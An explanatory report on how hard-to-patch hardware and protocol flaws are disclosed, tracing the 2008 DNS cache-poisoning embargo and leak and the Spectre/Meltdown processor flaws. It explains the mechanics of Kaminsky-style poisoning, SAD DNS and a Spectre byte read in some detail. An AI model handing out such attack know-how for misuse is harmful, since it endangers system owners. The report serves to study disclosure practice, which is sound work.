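# Disclosure of hardware and protocol flaws that are hard to patch, and what it teaches about AI capabilities

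## How flaws are disclosed, and what makes one hard to patch

A security vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or a service that an attacker can exploit. Outside researchers find many of them, and since the late 1980s the computer industry has settled on a routine for handling them, called coordinated disclosure. The finder first privately tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public on an agreed date. Until then, everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret. During this period, called the embargo, the vendor (the company that makes or maintains the product) writes a patch.

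The routine assumes that a patch is possible. Some flaws are in chips already sold, or in protocols (the shared rules by which machines exchange data) that thousands of operators run. Telling the vendor about such a flaw may lead to only a partial patch, or none. Publishing the flaw could then give attackers a method that works for decades, but keeping it secret leaves the product's owners unable to protect themselves and does not stop attackers who find it on their own.

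### From discovery to public notice

Much of the vocabulary of disclosure comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has acted as a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders, vendors and governments. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018), given to a US Senate committee on CERT/CC's behalf, describes the disclosure process in five phases.

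Disclosure begins when someone discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator if the vendor is hard to reach or several vendors are involved. In the validation phase, the vendor checks that the report is accurate, estimates the damage an attacker could do, and ranks the report against others in the queue. During remediation, engineers isolate the fault, then change, test and package the code, while the parties plan the announcement. The finder, vendor and coordinator then publish their advisories. CERT/CC's current list, in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adds a deployment phase, in which the owners of vulnerable systems install the patch. A patch doesn't protect a system until it is installed, and for some of the flaws in later sections, the process stalls at deployment.

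The embargo lasts until the flaw is announced publicly. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer who helped discover the processor flaw Spectre, said at an October 2018 meeting on Spectre that the aim is to lower the risk of attack until a patch exists. *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*, the National Academies' proceedings of the meeting, gives the usual length as a few months. A leak becomes more likely as more people learn of the flaw. At the same meeting, Fred Schneider of Cornell University said that the people who can fix the flaw are told first, then those who can check and distribute the patch, and finally those whose data are at risk.

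An embargo also binds only the people who agreed to it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that anyone may notice the flaw, and that adversaries don't care about the vendor's testing schedule. Once there is evidence of attacks, or the details leak, the embargo is moot. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* tells all parties to be ready to publish whatever advice they have immediately. The people who set an embargo's length are therefore betting that the engineers will finish before somebody else finds the flaw.

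Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically with working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. Its supporters argue that customers need to know the whole risk to press vendors for repairs or buy something safer, and that other researchers can confirm only what they can reproduce. The opposite approach is indefinite secrecy, in the hope that attackers will not find what nobody has published. Some vendors prefer secrecy partly to avoid bad press. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* observes that data on the results of secrecy are hard to get because the flaws stay hidden. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two and by far the most popular choice. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from an international association of security response teams, cites an internet survey of about 400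 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% practised full disclosure. The survey doesn't show which practice protects users better, and most of the flaws these researchers handled were presumably ones that a vendor could patch.

### One vendor or many

Manion told the senators that disclosure is "largely a solved problem" when it involves one finder and one vendor, but "remains unsolved" when it involves many vendors. With only one vendor, both sides can follow established procedures to a result that each can accept.

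How hard a flaw is to patch depends on how the vendors relate to one another. In what CERT/CC calls a vertical supply chain, one vendor writes the fix and others have to build it into their own products. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* gives the example of a faulty software library in Android. The library's developer fixes it, Google adds the fix to Android, the phone maker updates its own version of Android, and the network carrier tests the result before customers get it. Each extra step makes the fix less likely to arrive on time, or at all.

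Flaws are harder to patch in a horizontal supply chain, where many vendors have built the same mistake into separate products and each must write its own fix. For example, CERT/CC found more than 23,000 Android apps with a weakness in how they set up encrypted connections, and dealt with thousands of vendors. If the mistake is in a protocol's specification, or in the reference implementation that vendors test their products against, usually every product that supports the feature needs repair. CERT/CC still ranks the 2002 flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex cases it has handled.

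According to Manion, the makers of the original component should hear first in a case of this size, followed by the vendors who build on it and, in rare cases, the large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure who would have to install the updates. This order is sensible, but no version of it is fair to everyone. The coordinator almost always misses some vendor, or leaves one with a finished patch waiting for the others. Sometimes a coordinator deliberately doesn't tell a vendor because that vendor's policy is to publish quickly.

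Leaks may be rarer than one would expect. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only "a few" leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had privately informed. This is a coordinator's account of its own record, and it leaves out any leaks that nobody noticed. CERT/CC still advises shorter embargoes for larger cases, because the chance that an embargo fails rises steeply with each added party.

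That advice conflicts with another CERT/CC practice. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, flaws that require changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system get a longer schedule than usual because they take longer to fix. These flaws very often involve the most vendors, so a weakness in a widely used protocol needs a long embargo when only a short one can be sustained.

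### Four causes

"Hard to patch" covers several different situations, and they do not all damage the embargo in the same way.

The flaw may be in manufactured hardware. A software vendor can send a correction over the internet, but a chip maker can at best change the parts of the chip's behaviour that it left adjustable. Kocher said that a real repair means redesigning the processor, testing it, building it into new machines, selling those machines and retiring the old ones. Even if new designs had been available on the day of the talk, Kocher thought it could take up to 30 years before manufacturers stopped making vulnerable versions, because old processor models are still used in other equipment long after laptops have dropped them. This was an upper estimate given in a speech, but it covers only manufacture, and the last vulnerable chips would stay in use for years afterwards.

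A flaw can also be hard to patch because it is in a protocol that all parties must change together. An operator who switches to a safer version alone may lose contact with everyone who has not switched, so each operator has a reason to wait for the others. SS7, the signalling system that connects the world's telephone networks, is an example covered in a later section.

A third cause is lost performance. Even when a repair exists or is possible, owners may reasonably not want it. Manion reported that the updates for Spectre and its sibling Meltdown slowed busy servers so much that operators might have to buy more machines, while individual users might gain little security from installing them. Manion advised users to consider carefully whether they needed the updates, which is unusual advice from an organization that works to get flaws fixed. FIRST likewise lists prohibitive expense and compatibility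 problems among the reasons a vendor may decide not to fix a flaw.

Finally, there may be nobody who owns the system. The vendor may have gone out of business. A decentralised system such as a blockchain may never have had one. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), in its current web edition, describes a stranger case under the heading "Who Owns an Algorithm?". CERT/CC had published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a program's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, can be made to misclassify by specially crafted inputs. Whom should it have told in private? The inventors of gradient descent do not run the systems in question, and a new paper from them would repair none. The developers who do use the method are too many and too scattered for anyone to list. (For a trained AI model even a willing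 owner may have no patch to offer: repair can mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out.)

A flaw is often hard to patch for more than one reason. Spectre, for example, is a hardware flaw, and repairing it also slows the processor. The reasons are still worth distinguishing because they affect who is working on a defense while the flaw is secret. A chip maker that cannot repair its chips can still use an embargo to prepare partial protection. If nobody owns the system, an embargo doesn't help, because nobody is preparing a defense.

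### Fix, mitigation, replacement

A complete fix removes a flaw, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes it harder to exploit or its exploitation less harmful. The residual risk is what an attacker can still do after the owner has installed the mitigation. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* makes a similar distinction, using definitions from the US Department of Defense, and reserves the word "remediation" for removing a flaw. Other bodies, such as FIRST, also use the word for changes that only mitigate a flaw, so a vendor who announces that it has remediated a flaw may have removed it or only mitigated it.

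Replacement means the owner discards the product and buys one without the flaw. This is as good as a complete fix for that owner, but it doesn't help anyone who keeps the old model. It also shifts the work and the cost from the vendor to the customer, who has to know about the flaw before deciding to pay.

CERT/CC regards mitigation advice as at best a temporary solution until the vendor finishes the real repair. That is right for most software, but Manion testified that only newly designed processors would fully resolve most of the Spectre and Meltdown variants, so the owner of an existing machine will have only the mitigation for as long as the machine lasts. Schneider thought neither a fix nor a mitigation was completely feasible for Spectre, since the available mitigations could slow the computer, might not work fully and might even leave the hardware unusable.

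### What should end the embargo?

An embargo ordinarily ends when the patch is released. If no complete fix is coming, it may end on a set date, when a mitigation is finished, or when the flaw leaks, or it may never end. Waiting until the flawed systems are replaced would mean keeping the secret for a generation, by Kocher's estimate.

The best reason for delay, given by Manion, is that telling the public about a flaw without also providing a defence helps the adversary. How much this matters depends on whether engineers are using the delay to build a mitigation. Once they have finished, or have concluded that they cannot build one, more secrecy adds nothing to the defence, and the chance that somebody else finds the flaw keeps growing. Meanwhile, customers keep buying the product without knowing it is vulnerable.

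But publication also informs attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves, which leaves owners who cannot afford a replacement worse off. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on how hard the flaw is to rediscover, how quickly owners can act on a warning, and how much protection the mitigation gives.

ISO/IEC 29147, the formal standard for vulnerability disclosure, dates from 2018, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2024 (ISO, 2018). It is written for vendors, so it offers limited help to someone who finds a flaw that has no vendor. A revision that began in September 2025 would extend it to anyone who practises disclosure, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 29147 rev*, the project page of the German standards body DIN.

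FIRST is more direct about flaws without a fix. It says a vendor that does not repair a flaw should publish a statement explaining why, and could point customers of a discontinued product to supported alternatives. FIRST also allows the finder or vendor to announce a flaw before a repair is ready, naming the product and the worst possible impact but giving no hint of how the attack works. CERT/CC advises against releasing partial information ("Don't tease") because, in its experience, a skilled person who knows that a feature contains a flaw can find it. The two positions are easier to reconcile when a patch is days away. In FIRST's example, the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, gave users five days' warning to prepare for a patch. If no patch is coming, such an announcement prompts attackers to look for the flaw and leaves owners with no defense, unless it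 includes steps they can take.

In July 2026, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts issued the newest guidance, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, and says vendors should set a time frame in advance and release their fix or mitigation advice within it.

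CERT/CC relies most heavily on a fixed deadline. Its policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It argues against keeping quiet about flaws that have no fix because, without responsible publication, finders often feel forced to go public themselves to put pressure on the vendor. A finder has no further obligation to a vendor that declines to act, and nobody has to wait indefinitely for a vendor that is making no progress.

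These rules work well for vendors who stall, but they give much less guidance on a vendor that is working hard on a fix that will take ten years. CERT/CC counts good-faith progress as a reason to delay publication, and a chip maker working on its next generation of processors could truthfully report progress every month. The policy also sets no upper limit on its extension for "hard changes" and specifies no event that would end it.

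## The DNS cache-poisoning fix of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as www.example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use to reach one another. In July 2008 the makers of almost all DNS software released patches on the same day for a flaw in the protocol. Because the flaw was in the protocol, it affected many vendors at once, and the patches could make an attack harder but could not remove the flaw. The organisers also took the unusual step of publishing the patches while keeping the details of the attack secret for what they hoped would be another month.

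### How a forged reply gets in

To look up the address for a name such as www.example.com, a home or office computer usually sends the name to a resolver, a server that an internet provider or employer typically runs. If the resolver has nothing stored about the name, it starts at one of the 13 root servers, which refers it to the servers for com. Those refer it to the server for example.com, which supplies the address. The resolver keeps the address in its cache for a period that the owner of example.com sets, called the time to live (TTL), which might be a minute or a day. Until the TTL runs out, the resolver answers everyone from the cache.

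One forged answer in the cache can therefore misdirect every customer of that resolver. Planting it is called cache poisoning, and the attacker doesn't need to intercept any traffic. DNS queries usually travel as single packets with no handshake beforehand, and a sender can put a false return address on a packet. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) lists four conditions for a resolver to accept a reply. The reply must repeat the question, come from the address the question went to, arrive at the address and port the question came from, and carry the same query number. A port is a number that directs a packet to a particular program on a computer. The resolver takes the first reply that meets all four conditions and ignores later ones, including the real one.

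In 2008 most resolvers picked one port at startup and used it for every query. An attacker could learn the port by getting the resolver to look up a name in a domain the attacker ran. The question and the addresses were known or easy to guess. That left the query number, a 16-bit field with 65,536 possible values, as the only part of the reply the attacker would not know.

Engineers had long known that this was weak. Paul Vixie, who later helped coordinate the 2008 patch, described the basic attack in 1995 in a section titled "What We Cannot Fix", as Bellovin (2008) pointed out in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*. In practice, most of the protection came from the TTL. If the attacker guessed wrong, the real answer went into the cache, and the attacker could not try again until it expired. With a TTL of one day and one guess per day, an attack would take about 180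 years on average. With 100 forged replies arriving before the real one, it would still take 655 days, according to Kaminsky (2008) in *Black Ops 2008*.

### What Kaminsky added

Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a way to avoid the wait. He found it by accident while working on a better way to stream video, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

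The TTL only prevents repeated attempts on the same name. An attacker can ask the resolver for 1.example.com, then 2.example.com, and so on. None of these names is in the cache, so each request makes the resolver send a new query and gives the attacker another chance. The attacker also chooses when each query starts, and can send forged replies before the real server has received the query.

Nobody visits 83.example.com, so the attacker uses the forged reply to gain control of www.example.com instead. A reply can refer the resolver to another server rather than answer the question, and it can include that server's address to save a further lookup. The forged reply refers questions about 83.example.com to a server named www.example.com and gives the attacker's address for it. The resolver stores that address, even if it already had the correct one.

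Resolvers already had a defence against stray records. In 1997 Eugene Kashpureff added records for unofficial top-level domains to ordinary replies, and resolvers everywhere accepted them. Developers responded with the bailiwick rule, under which resolvers accept records from the servers for example.com only for names inside example.com. Kaminsky's forged record satisfies this rule because www.example.com is inside example.com.

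An attacker could also impersonate the servers for com, which would capture every name ending in .com. Refusing queries from outsiders gave little protection, because a mail server inside the network will look up a name to check the sender of a message, and a browser will look one up to load an image. Kaminsky described how an attacker could then read a company's mail, or request a password reset at a website and intercept the message. The attacker might also obtain a security certificate for someone else's site, because many certificate authorities confirmed domain ownership by email.

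### The arithmetic

A single forged reply has a 1 in 65,536 chance of carrying the right query number. If an attacker sends 100 forged replies per attempt, all with different numbers, the chance rises to 100 in 65,536, so the attacker needs about 655 attempts on average. If the attacker doesn't have to wait for the TTL to expire between attempts, each one lasts only until the real server answers, typically a tenth of a second. The 655 attempts then take about a minute instead of almost two years.

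The patch made resolvers choose a new random port for every query, so the attacker had to guess the port as well. Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, CERT/CC's own study of the case, puts the gain at about 14 bits, or some 16,000 ports. A forged reply then has about a 1 in 1.07 billion (2^30) chance of succeeding. With 100 replies per attempt, the expected number of attempts rises from 655 to about 10.7 million. At a tenth of a second each, these would take 12 days of continuous attack. The real gain varied between products. Kaminsky gave odds from 1 in 164 million to 1 in 2.1 billion, which correspond to between 2,500 and about 33,000 ports.

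An attacker can of course send far more than 100 replies per attempt. Suppose the attacker sends R packets per second, and each attempt lasts W seconds. If there are P possible ports and I possible query numbers, an attempt succeeds with probability RW/(PI). An attack of T seconds has room for T/W attempts, so while the total chance is small, it is roughly

RT/(PI).

Hubert (2008) noticed in *the mathematics of kaminsky spoofing probability*, a few weeks after the patch, that W cancels out, so only the total number of forged packets, RT, matters. If the domain has several official servers and the attacker can't tell which one the resolver will use, the chance is also divided by the number of servers. The attacker reaches a 50% chance when RT is about 0.69 times PI. Hubert and van Mook calculated that at 7,000 packets per second, a modest 4.5 megabits per second, this takes 7 seconds with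 one port and about 116 hours with 64,000.

The patch therefore only multiplied the attacker's work by the number of ports. An attacker with a connection ten times as fast still needs only a tenth of the time.

### Choosing a partial repair

DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the protocol, already offered a complete fix in principle. It adds digital signatures to DNS records so that a resolver can detect a forgery. The Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains the widely used DNS program BIND, called DNSSEC "the only definitive solution" in *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), but added that nobody could realistically expect immediate deployment. DNSSEC also protects only domains whose owners have signed their records. Kaminsky wanted a fix that covered every domain, even if its owner did nothing, and that left the normal behaviour of DNS unchanged.

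The second requirement ruled out some attractive ideas. One proposed patch changed a single character of code so that a resolver would keep the record of a domain's official server until its TTL expired. But if Google moved to a new server, resolvers might keep using the old one for 95 hours. Kaminsky thought no operator would install anything that risked an outage that long.

Random ports required no cooperation from domain owners. They also worked against attacks that the engineers had not thought of, which mattered because Kaminsky knew of about 15 variants. Schneier points out in *The DNS Vulnerability* that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had already built random ports into the program djbdns in 2000 as a general precaution. However, ISC warned that patched versions of BIND would be noticeably slower on servers that handled 10,000 or more queries per second, and some operators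 had to change firewall rules that allowed DNS traffic from only one port.

### Telling about 150 vendors

CERT/CC first heard of the flaw on 19 March 2008. On 31 March, engineers from Microsoft, Cisco, the BIND team and others met at Microsoft's campus in Redmond and agreed on the fix, according to Sophos' *Dan Kaminsky Strikes Again With DNS Vulnerability*. They set 8 July as the date for a joint release.

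CERT/CC then had to find everyone else who had written DNS software, without explaining the flaw to the whole industry. It first sent a survey that gave no details and asked vendors whether they had their own implementation. A second, encrypted message contained the technical description and the schedule. CERT/CC contacted roughly 150 vendors in all. The vendor list in the CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) shows that Hewlett-Packard and Fujitsu were notified on 21 April, Apple and Debian on 5 May, and Gentoo, a volunteer Linux project, only on 6 June. The list has no notification date for a few affected vendors, such as Blue Coat, so CERT/CC may have missed them. Force10, a maker of network equipment, first reported that its products were unaffected and had to correct this after publication.

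The secret held for 111 days, more than twice the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows. This is a surprisingly good result given CERT/CC's warnings about large embargoes. Faber concluded that the long private phase had added only minimal risk, but that judgement depends on the absence of visible attacks. Schneier was less sure because other people could have found the same flaw, and he later added a note that someone had found it before Kaminsky. Still, nobody has identified a leak before 8 July that harmed anyone.

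### A patch without an explanation

On 8 July the vendors released their patches, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) and US-CERT, the US government's warning team, published notices. These listed the known weaknesses, such as the short query number and the fixed port, and mentioned new research that had produced "extremely effective exploitation techniques", but did not explain the techniques. CERT/CC stated that the patches "cannot completely prevent cache poisoning", so operators knew that they were installing a mitigation.

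Kaminsky planned to give the details on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. *An Astonishing Collaboration* asked other researchers not to speculate in public for the thirty or so days until then, because "the code doesn't (always) install itself". Anyone who worked out the flaw and reported it privately could share the stage at Defcon, another conference that summer. Kaminsky also admitted not wanting the talk spoiled.

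Random ports disguised the flaw well. An attacker who compared the old and new software would see that the vendors were worried about guessing, which everyone had known about since 1995. Nothing in the new code pointed directly to the endless random names or the misleading referral. This was still a partial release of the kind that CERT/CC now advises against.

Many experts doubted there was anything to find. *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (Gilmore, 2008) quotes an exchange on a mailing list for DNS operators in which one engineer called the official description a "very weak claim" and asked what was really new. Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano was also sceptical. On 9 July Kaminsky briefed several doubters in confidence, and Ptacek then published a retraction with the words "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong.", which iang (2008) reposted approvingly.

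This settled the matter for people who trusted Ptacek, but other professionals still had to justify emergency work on critical servers to their employers. Bejtlich (2008), in *Re: Speculation*, objected that advisers "cannot tell our executives 'trust Dan'", because they needed details to weigh costs against benefits. Vixie (2008) replied that several respected DNS engineers had also seen the details and were vouching for them, and that full publication on the first day would have put the attack into circulation before anyone could patch. Vixie was right on the narrow point, but Bejtlich's complaint would apply to any flaw announced this way, because the operators who most need persuading have been told the least.

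Even after the briefing, Ptacek (2008) had a different objection, which was that the request covered researchers who might find the flaw on their own and had promised nothing. Aitel (2008), who ran the mailing list where they were arguing, saw no reason not to investigate and announced that he would approve posts with real theories about the bug.

In *DNS Speculation*, the reverse engineer Halvar Flake (2008) objected to researchers agreeing not to try to work out the flaw in public. He supposed that a person with some security background would need N days to work it out, and that a clever criminal with money at stake might need a quarter of that. Without public attempts, nobody learns what N is. If N is 4, the criminals have the attack after one day, while everyone else believes they have thirty. In that case, Flake argued, "we are buying people a warm and fuzzy feeling" instead of time.

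### Thirteen days

On 21 July, 13 days after the patch, Flake guessed that an attacker would request a series of invented names and forge referrals that gave the attacker's address as that of a real server. Flake had done almost no work on network protocols and had been reading a beginner's text on DNS for a few minutes every other evening. Flake added that the guess was "almost certainly wrong".

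*Kaminsky DNS Flaw Details Leaked Accidentally* (Prince, 2008) reported that a post on Matasano's blog confirmed Flake's guess later that day. The post, which began "The cat is out of the bag", had been prepared for the day of the official announcement. Matasano soon took it down and Ptacek apologised, but copies had already spread. In *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, natron (2008), who saved a copy, wrote that Flake's version was close but incomplete and that Matasano had supplied the missing parts. Kaminsky's public response, reproduced in CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date*, began "Patch. Today. Now."

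Attack code was available on 23 July in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and breaking into systems. Attacks had been confirmed by 30 July. One of the first attacks poisoned an AT&T server and, according to DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, affected the person who wrote the first published attack code.

Around 150 vendors kept the secret until the patch came out, some of them for eleven weeks, and the first step of the leak came from somebody who had been told nothing. This counts against Schneier's view that the leak happened because too many people knew. The situation changed on 8 July, when every capable researcher learned that a small and well-documented protocol had a serious flaw. Kaminsky later said that the first outsider had worked it out in about two days, and told the Black Hat audience that "All patches can be reverse engineered", according to Redmond Channel Partner's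 *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks*.

The confirmation did come from an insider, and the secrecy helped bring it about. Kaminsky had briefed Ptacek because withholding the details had made experts doubt the flaw. Without that briefing, Flake's post might have remained one theory among several a while longer, though probably not until 6 August.

Flake was therefore right about how quickly a determined person could find the flaw, but the secrecy may still have helped. The first confirmed attacks came 22 days after the patch, but only nine days after the details became public. If criminals worked out the flaw in the first week, they either didn't use it or used it without anyone noticing. Unnoticed attacks are hard to rule out, since a poisoned cache can expire without leaving much evidence, but the observed attacks followed the published details closely.

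### Who had patched

How much the lost two weeks mattered depends on how fast operators were installing the patch. Faber measured this from network traffic records by checking whether each machine sent its queries from changing ports or always from the same one.

When measurements began a few days after the release, 70% of the home users' machines were vulnerable. This fell to 47% after the first weekend and hardly changed in the second week. Among servers inside organisations, 62% were vulnerable at first. That share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first week and about 8 points in each later week, then stopped falling after a month, with 25% still vulnerable.

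Going by these figures, roughly half of each group was vulnerable when the details leaked. If the secret had lasted until 6 August, the share would have been closer to a quarter. So the leak probably doubled the number of easy targets when attack code first appeared, assuming operators would have patched just as quickly without the alarm the leak caused.

Faber judged that the planned 30 days would have been sufficient. This is reasonable if it means that keeping the flaw secret longer would have gained little, because most of the people who were going to patch had done so within a month, but 30 days was not sufficient for the remaining 20–25%.

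Kaminsky's own figures, in CircleID's *Day 30*, were more encouraging. By the time of the talk, the patch protected more than 120 million broadband users, 42% of all subscribers, and 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched their mail servers. Another 15% of those companies had trouble with network address translation, in which a gateway lets many machines share one internet address. Such gateways often replace the random port with a predictable one, so an operator could install the patch correctly and get no benefit. Kaminsky (2009), in *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure*, gave an overall patch rate of about 66%, compared with an expected 50% after a full year.

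### Attacks on patched resolvers

The patch was about as strong as Hubert had predicted. On 8 August, two days after the talk, the Russian physicist Evgeniy Polyakov reported poisoning a fully patched resolver in 10 hours with two ordinary desktop computers and a fast network link, according to The New York Times' *Leaks in Patch for Web Security Hole* (2008). A week earlier, Hubert had calculated that an attacker who could deliver 50,000 packets per second would have an 8% chance of success within two hours and a 64% chance within a day.

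Network operators disagreed about how much this mattered. Joe Greco, who ran a small network company in Milwaukee, had expected an attack on a patched server to take about a week and found 10 hours disheartening. Vixie answered that 11 seconds at 10 megabits per second had been a severe problem, but 10 hours at 1,000 megabits per second was not, because an operator should notice such a flood. This is a fair defence of the patch for a well-run network, but a server that nobody watched was still exposed to a slower version of the original attack.

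In January 2009 Hubert and van Mook's document made random ports a formal requirement for resolver software. But Longin (2022), in *Melting the DNS Iceberg*, tested 146 resolvers behind web applications and found two still vulnerable to a Kaminsky-style attack.

A greater threat to the patch was that an attacker might find the port without guessing it. In 2020 a team from the University of California, Riverside, and Tsinghua University published a way to do this, called SAD DNS. A computer normally returns an error message when a packet arrives at a closed port, and Linux limited the total number of these messages it sent in a given period. The attacker sends a batch of forged probes that appear to come from the real DNS server, each to a different port, and then sends one probe to a closed port from the attacker's own address. If all the ports in the batch were closed, their error messages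 have used up the limit and the last probe gets no reply. If the last probe does get a reply, at least one port in the batch was open.

This let the attacker find the port first and the query number second. The two numbers had been secure because an attacker had to guess both at once. With 14 bits of port, that meant 2^14 times 2^16, or 1.07 billion, combinations. Guessing them separately reduces this to 2^14 plus 2^16, or about 82,000. The team found that around a third of the open resolvers on the internet were vulnerable. Linux developers responded by randomly varying the cap on error messages, which again left the DNS protocol unchanged.

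In October 2025 ISC patched two more cache-poisoning flaws in BIND. One was a weak random number generator, which in some circumstances let an attacker predict both the port and the query number. The other caused BIND to accept some extra records in replies when it should have rejected them. Both were ordinary programming errors that ISC could fix by itself. But each disabled a protection that had been necessary since 2008 only because resolvers could not distinguish real records from forged ones.

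### The complete fix, slowly

With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its records with a private key, and the operator of the domain above it certifies the matching public key, in a chain that leads up to the root. A resolver that checks these signatures will reject a forged reply even if the attacker has guessed the port and the query number.

DNSSEC is hard to deploy because domain owners must sign their records and resolver operators must switch on checking, and neither group gains much until the other has acted. Signing also creates a new way to fail, since a domain with an expired signature becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Kaminsky had been neutral at best about DNSSEC before 2008 but became one of its advocates. The root zone's operators signed it in 2010.

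In 2025, APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, found that roughly a third of the world's internet users relied on resolvers that check signatures. But owners had signed well under a tenth of the names in .com, and these resolvers cannot detect a forged reply for an unsigned name. For most lookups, random ports and a 16-bit query number are still the main defence against forged replies.

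## Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2018

In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers and many of its phones. Either one lets an attacker read memory that should be off limits, such as another program's passwords or encryption keys. The chip makers had known about the flaws for seven months but could not repair the chips they had already sold, so they and a slowly growing group of software companies spent those months preparing mitigations.

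The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown held for 216 days, compared with 111 for the DNS embargo of 2008. It broke six days before the agreed date, when some patches were not ready. Congress then asked why several Chinese companies had apparently heard about the flaws before the US government did.

### How a discarded computation leaves a trace

Fetching a value from a computer's main memory takes several hundred clock cycles, and a processor that waited for every fetch would be idle much of the time. Chip designers reduce the waiting with a cache, a small, fast store that keeps copies of recently used data. A read from the cache is so much faster than a read from main memory that a program can measure the difference.

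Speculative execution uses the remaining waiting time. Programs are full of branches, where the next instruction depends on a test, such as whether a number is below some limit. If the limit is still on its way from memory, the processor predicts the result of the test from earlier results. It saves its registers (the slots that hold the values it is working on) and continues along the predicted path. This gains time unless the prediction was wrong, in which case the processor restores the registers and takes the other path. The program's results are the same either way, so designers had assumed that wrong predictions did not affect security.

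However, the processor does not restore the cache. Anything the discarded instructions fetched stays there, and an attacker can find out what it was by timing reads. This is a side channel, a way of learning a secret from a by-product of computation. Researchers had been using cache timing against encryption software for years. Speculative execution also let an attacker make the processor fetch a secret that the program would never have touched in a normal run.

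### One Spectre read

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, built their main example on two lines of ordinary code. With simpler names, they are:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[list[x] * 256]
```

The program receives a number x from a user, checks that x is a valid position in a list, and uses the entry at that position to look something up in a table. Without the check, a user could supply a very large x and read memory beyond the end of the list.

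The attacker first runs this code several times with valid values of x, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed. The attacker then pushes length and the table out of the cache, for example by reading a lot of unrelated data. Next, the attacker supplies an x far outside the list, chosen so that list[x] refers to a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory. Suppose that byte is 84, the code for a capital T.

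The processor has to fetch length from main memory before it can do the check. While it waits, it proceeds as if the check had succeeded. It reads list[x] and gets 84, multiplies this by 256, and requests position 21,504 of the table, which brings that part of the table into the cache. When length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the work, so the value of y never changes.

The attacker now times a read of the table at every multiple of 256 from 0 to 65,280, one position for each of the 256 values a byte can have. Only the read at position 21,504 is fast, so the secret byte must be 84 (21,504 divided by 256). Caches load data in blocks of 64 or 128 bytes, and multiplying by 256 puts each possible value in its own block. An attacker who cannot read the table directly can get the same information by timing a later call to the code.

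Repeating this with the next x gives the next byte. The team's unoptimised code read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, that could read the memory of the Chrome process it ran in. Chrome makes its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, so the script started a second thread that only counted, and used the count as a clock.

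In another form of Spectre, which needs no such check, the attacker trains the processor to mispredict where a jump in the program leads, so that it speculatively runs a fragment of the victim's code chosen by the attacker. Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, used this to read a host computer's memory from inside a virtual machine, at about 1,500 bytes per second after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation. This is serious for cloud companies, which rent virtual machines on the same computer to customers who do not trust each other.

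Spectre depends on the victim's software containing suitable code. Horn had not found a ready-made example of the two-step lookup in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The demonstration against the kernel used eBPF, a feature that lets ordinary users give the kernel small programs to run.

### Why Meltdown was easier to block

Meltdown does not rely on the victim's software. In 2017 operating systems normally placed the kernel's memory in every program's address space, which made switching between the program and the kernel faster. A permission bit kept programs from reading the kernel's memory. That memory usually included a map of all the machine's physical memory, so the same bit protected all the data stored there.

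On vulnerable processors, mostly Intel's, the permission check took effect too late. If a program tried to read a kernel address, the processor eventually raised an error and discarded the result, but it had already executed the next few instructions with the forbidden value. Those instructions could use the value to choose which table entry to read, and the attacker could then recover the value from the cache, as in Spectre. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues read memory this way at 3.2 to 503 kilobytes per second, depending on the machine. At the top speed, an attacker could copy a gigabyte in about 35 minutes.

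The operating system can block this by removing the kernel from each program's address space, which leaves the forbidden instruction nothing to read. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria had already written such a change for Linux, called KAISER. They had designed it against a lesser attack that revealed where the kernel was in memory, and only later learned that it also stopped Meltdown. Linux adopted the change as kernel page table isolation, and *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) gives the same history of it. The change is a mitigation, because the fault in the chip remains, but it protects against almost the whole attack and software vendors can distribute it online.

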